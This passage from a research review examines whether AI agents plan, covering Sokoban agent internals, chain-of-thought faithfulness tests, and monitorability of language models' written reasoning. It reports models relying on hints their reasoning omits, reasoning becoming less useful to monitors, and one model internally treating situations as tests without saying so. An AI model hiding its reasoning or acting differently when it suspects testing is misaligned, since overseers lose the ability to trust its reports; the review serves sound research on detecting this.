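The random controls worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route, some random directions worked far better than others, with standard deviations in success rate of more than 30 percentage points. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short way can make the agent avoid it. The trained directions were much more reliable, though, and the decoded plans changed as well. Bush and colleagues had marked only the first square of the long way, and in their examples the agent's new plan included the rest of it.

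Another experiment links the routes to the benefit of waiting. Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. They wrote into its memory that it would step into the corridor entrance, or that it would push the first box aside. At the right layer and strength, either change let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, without waiting, because supplying part of the plan replaced the time the agent needed to form it.

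These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues had less success on 24,000 positions from hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the actual push in 49 per cent of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent by the more generous count.

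This result probably differs from Bush and colleagues' 98.8 per cent because the two teams changed different things. A stored direction for the agent matters only when the agent is walking between boxes, because during a push the box's route determines where the agent steps. Taufeeque and colleagues tested positions of both kinds, while Bush and colleagues tested a walk. The agent seems to plan mainly for the boxes and to work out its own steps from those plans.

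Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Versions with more readable routes also gained more from waiting, as we would expect if the agent used the extra time to improve its routes. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

### How the network draws a route

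Probes show what a network stores but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this computation from the network's parameters, or weights.

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. Taking the same number from each square gives a map of the board, called a channel, and the three layers have 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every one and found 59 that mark future movements. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

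The network fills in these maps with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square to compute a new value from the neighbouring values. Some kernels extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target. The kernels that turn a route around a corner are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

For example, suppose the grid has columns a to c and rows 1 to 3. The agent can walk around the outside of these nine squares, but the box has to stay within them.

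| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | box | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | wall | floor |
| **1** | floor | wall | target |

1. The network marks possible first and last pushes. On a3, where the box is, it activates both "push right" and "push down". On c2 it activates "push down", because that push would put a box on the target.
2. The kernels extend these beginnings. "Push right" spreads from a3 to b3, and "push down" spreads from a3 to a2. Working backwards from the target, "push down" spreads from c2 to c3.
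3. The rightward route reaches c3 and joins the one that has grown back from the target. Together they form a complete plan: push right from a3 and b3, then down from c3 and c2.
4. The downward route reaches a1 and turns right, into the wall on b1. The network gives walls negative values, and the same kernels that extend routes now carry the negative value back through a1 and a2. This weakens "push down" on a3.
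5. Different directions on the same square suppress one another. "Push right" is now the stronger of the two on a3, so it shuts off "push down", and the agent walks to the left of the box to begin pushing.

In the real network, these stages overlap. The network also has separate channels for the near and more distant future, which let it plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

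The kernels contain a general fact about the game, that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the network applies it wherever a box is. This is hard to describe as a large store of familiar positions. Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as part of a learned model of the game, although nobody designed the network to have one.

The procedure has limits that a search program would not have. The agent trained on boards ten squares wide. With an adapted output, it could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however long it waited, because the values faded as the route got longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the agent solved zigzags up to 25 squares wide. Because they based this repair on their explanation of the failure, its success is good evidence that the explanation is right.

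### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues relied on examples for the second condition, that the agent judges plans by their predicted consequences. In one example, the agent first plans to move a box down a short corridor, where it would block the way to another box and target. A few internal steps later, a longer route has replaced that one. In another, the agent first plans to move two boxes to the same target, then changes one of the routes to lead to a different target.

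Bush and colleagues also changed the board while the agent was playing. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent found a way round it. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the agent changed its plan in three examples and ignored the shortcut in two. They chose the examples and designed the levels to make the plans easy to see, so we can't tell from these examples how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

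Tests of the negative values found in the later study provide more systematic evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues first examined one large level in which the network abandoned a route that had run into a wall. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the route and continued it straight through the wall. They then repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at moments when the network was abandoning part of a plan next to a negative value. The intervention preserved that part of the plan in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for the distant future, and in 49 per cent in those for the near future, where negative values also have other uses.

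The network therefore represents a route and also detects when it fails, which changes the plan. But it mostly checks whether a route is possible, which is a narrow kind of evaluation. A planner should also compare how good the possible routes are, and the evidence on this is less favourable.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study did find competing routes in the network, but the outcome depends more on which route connects the box to the target first than on a comparison of their values, so the network usually selects a short route.

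To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network picks the route it finishes first, so researchers can reverse its usual preference for short routes by giving the longer one a head start. In ordinary levels, this makes little difference because the shorter route tends to finish first.

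The agent plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, because it forms routes, drops those it finds blocked and acts on the rest. The case that it meets the second condition, dropping bad routes, is the weakest of the three, but the evidence is better than it is for Leela. Researchers have traced how the agent drops a blocked route in Sokoban, but nobody has traced in similar detail how Leela's network rejects a losing line.

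### How far the result extends

Sokoban suits this kind of agent unusually well. Every push moves one box by one square, and the network computes mainly by passing information between neighbouring squares, so it can mark out a route in its memory square by square. The right start and end points for a route are also obvious. In chess, by contrast, a bishop can cross the board in one move, and the opponent's reply may ruin the plan.

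Sokoban's simplicity also helped the researchers. Bush and colleagues had to guess what a plan would look like before they could probe for it, and in Sokoban that was easy. They also searched for a timed list of actions, which was a reasonable guess, but the search failed. If they had tried only that one, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. Taufeeque and colleagues depended less on a prior guess because they inspected every channel, but they couldn't identify a meaning for 21 of the 96. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan.

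Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same design four more times and found similar channels and kernels each time, so the result does not depend on a single training run. Bush and colleagues also tested two variants of the agent, one with nine layers run once per action and one with a single layer run nine times. Both stored readable routes that improved with waiting, and interventions on those routes could steer both agents. After five steps of waiting, the nine-layer agent solved 5.3 per cent more medium levels, but the single-layer agent solved only 0.8 per cent more. The benefit from extra time alone would therefore have given little evidence that the single-layer agent plans.

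They also studied an ordinary image-processing network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between actions. It could not improve a plan by waiting, but its routes became more accurate from one block to the next, up to about the tenth block for boxes and the sixteenth for the agent's own movements. In two of four example levels, it had a complete plan by the tenth block. This network is closer to a chess network, where any look-ahead has to fit into one forward pass.

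Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence, from a simplified version of Pac-Man that is also played on a grid. They consider it an open question whether an agent could learn to plan if its design and its environment's rules were less convenient.

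## Can a language model's written reasoning be read as a think-aloud report?

Bush and colleagues had to guess how a Sokoban agent would store a plan before they could look for one. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make this guess unnecessary. Given the knight puzzle, a model might write that the knight goes to g6, the pawn has to take it and the rook then mates on h4. This looks like one of de Groot's protocols, so researchers might analyse it in the same way.

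But de Groot's players could have thought in silence, whereas a language model's text is part of its computation. The model produces one token per forward pass, and each new token becomes input for the next pass. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model writes it down. Once the model has written that the pawn takes the knight, later passes can build on that move. Writing out moves can therefore let the model search much further than it could in a single pass.

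*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat the text as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message to a reader.

Such a state has to hold what the model needs for its next step, but it can leave out what made one move more attractive than another. Chess players' spoken reports have a similar gap, but psychologists have a theory of which reports to trust. No comparable theory exists for language models, so researchers test directly whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer.

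### Hints that models use without mentioning

Most of these tests plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other answers at random and ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
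4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic used hints to test reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write at length before answering. The rate at which the models mentioned a hint they had relied on was often below 20 per cent, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Another group compared three reasoning models with models that lacked this training and found the reasoning models substantially more faithful. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that this group tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people.

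*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even in response to ordinary questions with no planted hints. Some models had systematic biases that their text never mentioned, and some used plainly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models did better than others but still made both kinds of error.

A model's use of a hint can also be predictable before it writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on a model's internal activity from before the first word of reasoning. These probes matched a second language model, which read the entire text, at predicting whether the first model would use the hint. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the second model. The early probes' success does not prove that the answer was already fixed, because a probe can detect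 a strong leaning that later reasoning might still overturn.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model might mention the professor even though the hint had no influence, or omit the professor and still accurately describe the rest of its reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false report. Chess players' think-aloud reports are also useful, although they rarely show what suggested a move.

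A model also needs almost no calculation to use a simple hint. It can read that a professor favours answer B and lean towards B within one forward pass, much as a chess player is drawn to a familiar move. These experiments therefore show that the written reasoning often omits an influence on the answer, but not that it omits long calculations.

### When the answer depends on the text

Researchers can make a hint harder to use by disguising the answer. For example, the hint might give the answer's number as the remainder when 17 × 5 is divided by 4. A model that can't calculate this in a single pass has to write down some of the steps, so a reader can see that it used the hint.

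*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this idea on eleven models. The original experiment used only arithmetic of this kind, and the new one added multiplication of long numbers, logic puzzles, codes that need a second look-up, and rules applied repeatedly, each at three levels of difficulty. The need for written reasoning varied by model as well as by task. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without writing anything, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B depended heavily on written reasoning at the two harder levels.

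The models also tended to write out their working when they could have solved the task without it. Nobody had asked them to conceal anything, so this is evidence about their habits under ordinary instructions. Further training could change those habits, so this evidence is less secure than evidence from tasks that a model cannot solve without writing out its working.

Changing the text gives more direct evidence of what it does. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the models needed it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts errors and lets the model continue, which tests whether a wrong step changes what follows. In the knight puzzle, a researcher could insert the false statement that a black bishop can block the rook's check. If the model still played the knight to g6, the written line might have had no influence, or the model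 might have detected the error and disregarded it. The paper concludes that the text's causal role depends on the difficulty of the task.

On easier tasks, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Boppana and colleagues, who call such reasoning "performative". Chess players can also keep reasoning aloud after they have settled on a move.

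There is some evidence that models do much of their reasoning for tasks with several steps in the text itself. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probing method called Tele-Lens to measure how much of the later reasoning was already present in a model's internal activity. They found that the models mostly prepared the next small step and had no precise plan for the whole solution. A probe can miss a plan stored in an unexpected form, as the first attempts to read a timed list of actions from the Sokoban agent showed, but the finding fits the other evidence that models need to write out their reasoning when a problem is hard.

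Training can change how well a model's written reasoning reflects its computation without changing its accuracy. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints, 75 per cent of which were correct, so a model that copied the hint could get about 75 per cent right. Accuracy levelled off near that figure under ordinary reinforcement learning and under most of the four modified training methods. But the modified methods made the reasoning more faithful, by measures that included how often it mentioned the hint and how often the model followed a wrong one. Accuracy alone did not show how the model had reached its answer, just as a single chess move does not show how the player chose it.

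### A rhyme chosen before the line

The clearest case of planning that never appears in the text is the "grab it" couplet from the first section, which Anthropic studied in 2025. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed, so the model had been preparing for a particular ending.

This study examined one model in detail. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler tests for use on many models. They could change the rhyme a model produced by steering its internal activity. The same method worked for question answering, including a question whose answer was "whale".

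Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for information about the coming rhyme in three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Their probes detected it at the break between the two lines, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui used activation patching, the method that Jenner and colleagues applied to Leela, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

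The two results may be compatible because the interventions test different things. Steering can show that a model will follow a plan researchers insert. Patching replaces information the model has formed itself, which tests whether the model normally depends on that information. A model might also settle on the rhyme later in the line, after the point that Ma and Rui patched. Nainani and colleagues did not find planning in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which is consistent with the patching results. Models commonly seem to contain information about a future word, but there is less evidence that they use it early.

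The rhyme experiments also cover only a short distance, usually one line of verse. Claude represented two possible endings, but nobody has shown that it worked out where each would lead and compared them. The experiments are therefore good evidence for look-ahead but much weaker evidence for search.

### Solving problems without writing

Making a model answer immediately is the nearest equivalent of blitz chess. It limits hidden computation more strictly than a chess clock does, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, while a hurried player may search at an unknown speed or think during the opponent's turn.

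In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt tested whether models solve more competition mathematics problems when meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, separates the problem from the answer. Without written reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of relatively easy problems, and 51 per cent with filler. The improvement was far too large to be chance. In earlier tests, models released before 2024 had gained nothing from filler.

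Filler resembles the pauses that improved the Sokoban agent's play, except that the agent could build on earlier results during its pauses. Filler lets a language model do more computation in parallel, but the model can't use the filler words to pass a result from its last layer back to its first, because the experimenter chooses them. The improvement from filler shows that a model can do useful computation while processing text unrelated to the problem.

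Models need written reasoning less as they get better at predicting text. Researchers measure prediction by perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens that actually occur, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), found that lower perplexity after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, improves a model's ability to reason without written steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence from several sources for the same link with perplexity,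 and called on all the leading laboratories to publish their perplexity figures.

The newest models fit this trend. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

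One suggested cause of Astra's shorter reasoning is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers several times before producing a token. Looping would allow more steps in a row without writing. The Information reported that Astra uses this design, and the Sokoban agent has a similar one. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examined whether looping could explain the shorter reasoning. According to a Chinese edition of the article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Raschka thinks it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs to write less. The same page reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4.

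Raschka's explanation has a parallel in chess. The masters in Gobet's study considered fewer candidate moves than class A players, but this doesn't suggest that they were hiding others. Similarly, a model that writes less may be searching inside the network instead, or it may recognise more and have less to search. A model that succeeds without writing out its reasoning could be doing either, as could a strong blitz player.

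### Language models at the chessboard

A chess program can check written reasoning in detail by testing whether every move in a line is legal and how good it is. But the large benchmarks mainly report the moves models play. *ChessArena* (2025) tested language models in several modes, including a "bullet" mode that forbids written thought. The table shows results from the other modes. An unreadable answer is one in the wrong format, and the top-move rate is the benchmark's measure of how often a model finds a leading move.

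| Model and mode | Given a list of legal moves? | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves | Top-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 78.6% |
| o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 44.3% |
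| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% | 33.8% |
| Maia-1100 | No | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

OpenAI's o3 rarely broke the rules of chess, but in standard games it often failed to state its move in the required form. By contrast, almost a third of the moves from the small Qwen model, which had been trained for chess, were illegal when it had no list of legal moves. If the moves in its written lines were illegal at the same rate, and independently of one another, only about a third of its three-ply lines would be entirely legal (0.693³ ≈ 0.33). Imagined positions are probably harder to keep track of than the one on the board, so the true share could be lower.

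Maia-1100, a network that imitates human players rated around 1100, wrote nothing and had the highest top-move rate of all. So a fluent explanation is not evidence that a model chooses better moves than a system that only predicts what people would play.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) also found that its strongest model reached a rating of only 758 against a chess program, about the level of an average online player. Some models lost only because they made too many invalid actions or used too many turns. Reasoning models did best, while most others struggled to score 50 per cent. All these models are now old, so their ratings are a poor guide to current ones. Comparing reasoning models with other models is also weaker evidence that written reasoning helps than the experiment by Pleiss and colleagues, who had the same model, GPT-5, play with more and less of it.

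A model can write a line that is legal and correct but has nothing to do with the move it plays. The best evidence comes from four-in-a-row, where Chen and colleagues found that the deeper parts of the lines that models wrote did not help to predict their moves. Counting the plies in the text would have made these models look more like planners than their moves did. Whether the same is true of current models at chess is an open question that can't be settled from the moves in the benchmarks.

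### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to compare what the model writes with its internal activity. To read that activity, Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. The first describes a set of internal numbers in ordinary language. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

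In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies with other methods. This matters because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description could help to recover the numbers and still mislead a reader about what they mean.

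Other tools track a model's computation as it writes. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a similar technique to every token of written reasoning and train a classifier on the results to detect where the text does not match the computation.

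For the knight puzzle, such a tool might show that the rook's move to h4 was active before the model wrote anything. That would reveal unwritten look-ahead, but researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model's choice of the knight move depended on it. In the December statement, Lindsey is similarly cautious about the method in general. Anthropic has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activity into text is proving workable, and the company already runs monitors based on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

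## Which tests would separate a planner from a recogniser?

Researchers can adapt every test used on chess players to a machine, but a planner and a recogniser can produce the same result in most of them. The table compares these tests with two that research on human chess barely uses. One gives the agent a new goal, and the other changes a plan inside the network.

| Test | A planner should | A recogniser should | Machine version | Main confound |
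|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Describe lines that affect its choice | Name a move, or lines that make no difference | Edit the written reasoning and see whether the action changes | The model may copy a phrase without following the argument |
| Recall | Remember real positions well | Do the same | Probe for useful features of the position | Both kinds of agent need those features |
| Limited time | Choose worse moves | Lose little | Limit forward passes, internal steps, search nodes or written words | Recognition may also take several steps |
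| Working-memory load | Lose track of lines | Lose little | Erase or damage components that store future moves | The damage may also harm perception |
| Misleading positions | Reject a familiar move that fails | Play the familiar move | Make a small change that spoils the usual move | A planner may stop too early, and a recogniser may know the exception |
| Unfamiliar positions | Keep much of its strength | Lose most of it | Use scrambled boards, new rules or disguised names | Broad learned rules may still work |
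| Fitted depth | Choose moves that only a deep search favours | Choose moves that look good at once | Fit a search program to the agent's moves | A network can learn to copy a search program's moves |
| Changed goal | Change its action at once | Continue as before | Give a new goal in the same situation | The agent may have a stored habit for each goal |
| Changed plan | Follow a workable new plan | Show no matching change | Write a different future action into the network's activity | Any strong disturbance may change behaviour |

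### Adapting the chess tests

For a machine, "time" can mean several things. Researchers can vary how many forward passes a chess network makes per turn, or how many internal steps the Sokoban agent runs before it acts. They can also limit the nodes a search program examines, or the words a language model writes before it answers. Each limit affects only one kind of computation, so a language model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning can still look ahead within a forward pass.

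If a machine plays worse with less computation, we can't tell from that alone whether it was planning or recognising patterns, and the same is true of people who play worse in blitz. A more informative test measures how much computation the agent needs as plans get longer. The test positions should vary the length of the plan while keeping the distance across the board the same, because greater distance alone can require more steps of computation.

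The working-memory test can be more precise in a network because researchers can choose which part to disturb, whereas counting backwards may disturb everything a chess player is doing. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the Sokoban agent's stored routes, they let the network recompute them from the current board. The agent could still react to what it saw, but it could not carry a plan from one step to the next. Such a test also needs a comparison, and erasing other stored information did much less harm.

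*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that receives images and writes out its reasoning before deciding where to go. When the researchers replaced only the reasoning, the model's F1 score for navigation decisions fell from 72 to 12 per cent, but the average error in its paths rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The written reasoning therefore seems to control some outputs much more than others.

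The model might have copied a phrase such as "turn right", so the researchers also tried reversing only the direction the reasoning recommended, while keeping the reasoning plausible. Even a model that follows such reasoning may not be planning, because the reasoning could be a single remembered rule applied without comparing alternatives.

Tests that rely on moves alone are harder to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that DeepMind's network drops from a rating of 2750 to closer to amateur level in Chess960. A planner would get worse too, so the size of the drop means little until researchers measure how far a program known to search drops under the same conditions.

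Misleading positions have the opposite problem, since an agent that looks ahead can still play the wrong move, as Leela's network sometimes does.

### Change the goal

Animal researchers have a standard test for separating actions aimed at a goal from habits. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the design, which is known as outcome devaluation:

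1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat receives pellets together with an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. A comparison group gets the pellets and the injection on different days and still likes the pellets.
3. Both groups return to the lever, which no longer produces any food.

A rat that was pressing to get pellets now presses less than the comparison group. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing, even though it would refuse a pellet. The researchers withhold the food in the last step so that the rat can't learn from experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

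A gentler version lets animals eat or drink their fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had been working for on one day, and a different flavour on another. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour it delivered.

The result also depends on how the animal was trained. Rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, but in one of Bouton's experiments they were still pursuing the goal after about 1,054. Presses earned food only during a tone, and only during about half the tones. When food could be earned during every tone, a habit developed. A single test result therefore applies only to an agent at one stage of training and in one kind of situation.

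This design suits artificial agents better than chess players. A grandmaster has spent years trying to win, but researchers can give an agent that takes instructions a new goal in one sentence. They can also restore exactly the same situation, switch off learning and look at the agent's first action. In the knight puzzle from the first section, they might tell the agent to keep its knight for the next ten plies. A planner would see that the pawn can take the knight on g6 and choose another move. A recogniser that responds to the cornered king would still play the knight to g6.

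In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a small language model they had trained on demonstrations of household tasks in a text game. The model won 60 per cent of new games. They then built 812 pairs of goals. Both goals in a pair shared the same situation, history and available actions, but no action helped with both.

The model ranked a suitable action first for both goals in only 19.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for random choice. In more than half of its errors, it chose an action that suited the other goal. This pattern was hard to detect from the share of games it won.

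The model nevertheless represented the consequences of its actions, though it often did not use them to choose an action. Before the model acted, a probe could read what the action would do, such as whether an object would end up clean or hot. The probe was more than 97 per cent accurate, even when the same command had different results in different situations.

Guo and colleagues then trained the model to rank the same actions under different goals. After this training, it won 92 per cent of new games, and only 6.4 per cent of its decisions suited the wrong goal. They conclude that it now chooses actions based on the goal rather than habit. But it may have learned a separate habit for each combination of situation and goal, so the test is less informative after this kind of training. Researchers should test the agent with kinds of goals it has not practised.

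Agents can also be slow to change for reasons unrelated to planning. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests in which language models had to switch between goals such as reducing emissions and making a profit. In a 32-step version, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently adopted the new goal within ten steps. The others may have planned well but given too much weight to their earlier instructions or actions. Researchers can check that an agent follows the new goal when one obvious action is enough, just as they can check that a rat refuses the pellets.

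### Change the rules separately

An agent can also pass a change-of-goal test by using stored predictions. Suppose it has learned M(s, s′), which measures how much time it can expect to spend in situation s′ after starting from s. It has separately learned R(s′), the reward in each situation. It can then calculate the value of s:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Researchers call M a successor representation. When the goal changes, the agent can adapt immediately by putting the new rewards into the sum, without imagining any sequence of actions. But when actions start to have different consequences, M is out of date, and the agent makes mistakes until it learns new predictions.

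*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that separates this strategy from planning. People first learned two sequences. Situation 1 led to 3 and then to 5, which paid $10. Situation 2 led to 4 and then to 6, which paid $1.

They then relearned only the second half of each sequence. In one condition, the two payments changed places. In the other, the payments stayed the same, but 3 now led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Finally, people chose between situations 1 and 2, which they had not seen since the first phase.

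Situation 2 was now the better choice in both conditions, so a planner would choose it both times. A habit learner would still choose situation 1 both times, because it had no chance to update its stored value. An agent with stored predictions would choose situation 2 when the payments had changed, but situation 1 when the connections had changed. People adapted to both changes but did significantly better when only the payments had changed, which suggests that they mix planning with stored predictions.

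Researchers should therefore change the goal in some trials and the rules in others. In the knight puzzle, they could announce that a rook may move at most three squares. The rook on d4 can then no longer reach h4, so a planner should give up the knight sacrifice, even though the board and the goal have not changed.

### Change the plan

Researchers can sometimes write something like a new plan into a neural network, which nobody can do with a grandmaster's mind. They first have to find the network's existing plan, using a decoder that doesn't construct the plan itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that predicts every step of an agent's route at once. A decoder that predicted one action at a time could use each prediction to guess the next, and might produce a sensible route even if the network had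 stored only the beginning.

Researchers then have to show that the network uses the plan. Ma and Rui found that some language models still rely on the last word of a couplet's first line, even though a probe can read the coming rhyme elsewhere in their activity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers removed internal features that represent a coming word. These features helped the models choose between "a" and "an", and smaller models seldom had any of them active. This is evidence that the models look ahead a very short distance, but not that they compare plans.

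Removing a plan can show that an agent needs it. Replacing the plan is a stronger test, because researchers can predict what the agent should do instead. Bush and colleagues did this when they made the Sokoban agent take a longer route.

However, an agent that followed every inserted plan would not be judging plans by their consequences. Researchers should therefore insert some plans that work and some that fail after a few steps. A planner should follow the plans that work and abandon those that fail. Researchers also need to test random changes of the same size as a control, because these sometimes sent the Sokoban agent the long way round too.

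### Try the tests on systems with known workings

Before using these tests on an unknown agent, researchers should try them on systems they already understand. Research on animals shows why. Apes and ravens had seemed to plan because they chose tools they could use only later, sometimes after more than half a day. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested a simple learning program in simulations of the same experiments.

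The program stored one value for each action in a given situation and another for each situation or object. During training, the tool led to food so often that it gained a high value. The program then chose it over useless objects, as the animals had. The program reproduced the main patterns in both studies, although it could not simulate any outcome. A simpler program, which stored no values for objects, did not reproduce them. Researchers who had compared the animals only with the simpler program might have concluded that the animals must be planning.

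*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulated agents to check the two-step task in a similar way. It found that agents that never plan can look as if they do under certain conditions.

For board games, researchers can use networks whose every weight has a stated purpose. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), language models wrote such networks from the rules, without training. Each network chooses its move in one forward pass and does not search.

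One of these networks plays a small version of Connect Four, in which three in a row wins. It uses a few tactical rules and a table of 751 exceptions to get the best possible result from all 104,399 positions where play can continue. Another can force mate with a king and rook against a king from every position, even when this takes 31 plies, by looking up a stored distance to mate. Even perfect play over a long line therefore doesn't prove that a network is planning.

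The standard Connect Four board has far too many positions for such a table, so the network for that board uses tactical rules alone. It won more than 99 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 800 against a program that searched four plies ahead. Testing it only against the random opponent would not have revealed its inability to plan.

Losing to a search program is not a reliable sign of a recogniser either. A similar network, written by a different language model, won about 27 per cent of its games against a four-ply search. The two search programs scored positions differently, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest the outcome depends on the quality of the rules and the opponent, as well as whether the network searches.

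A useful set of reference systems would include these hand-written networks, a program with an adjustable search depth, and the Sokoban agent, in which researchers have partly traced the planning. It should also include a network trained to copy the search program's moves, with only one or two layers because a deeper network might learn to look ahead. If a test cannot distinguish this network from the search program, it is measuring the quality of the moves and not how the system found them.

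### How much is one result worth?

Reference systems also allow researchers to estimate how strongly a test result should count. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the result for a planner / probability of the result for a recogniser

The new odds that the agent is a planner are the previous odds multiplied by this ratio. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with even odds, a probability of 50 per cent.

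- **Weak test:** The agent has to find a good move in an unfamiliar position. Suppose 80 per cent of planners and 50 per cent of recognisers pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.80 / 0.50, or 1.6, which raises the probability that the agent is a planner to 62 per cent.
- **Strong test:** The agent has to give up a familiar move as soon as a new rule spoils it. Suppose 70 per cent of planners and 5 per cent of recognisers pass. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.05, or 14, which raises the probability to 93 per cent.

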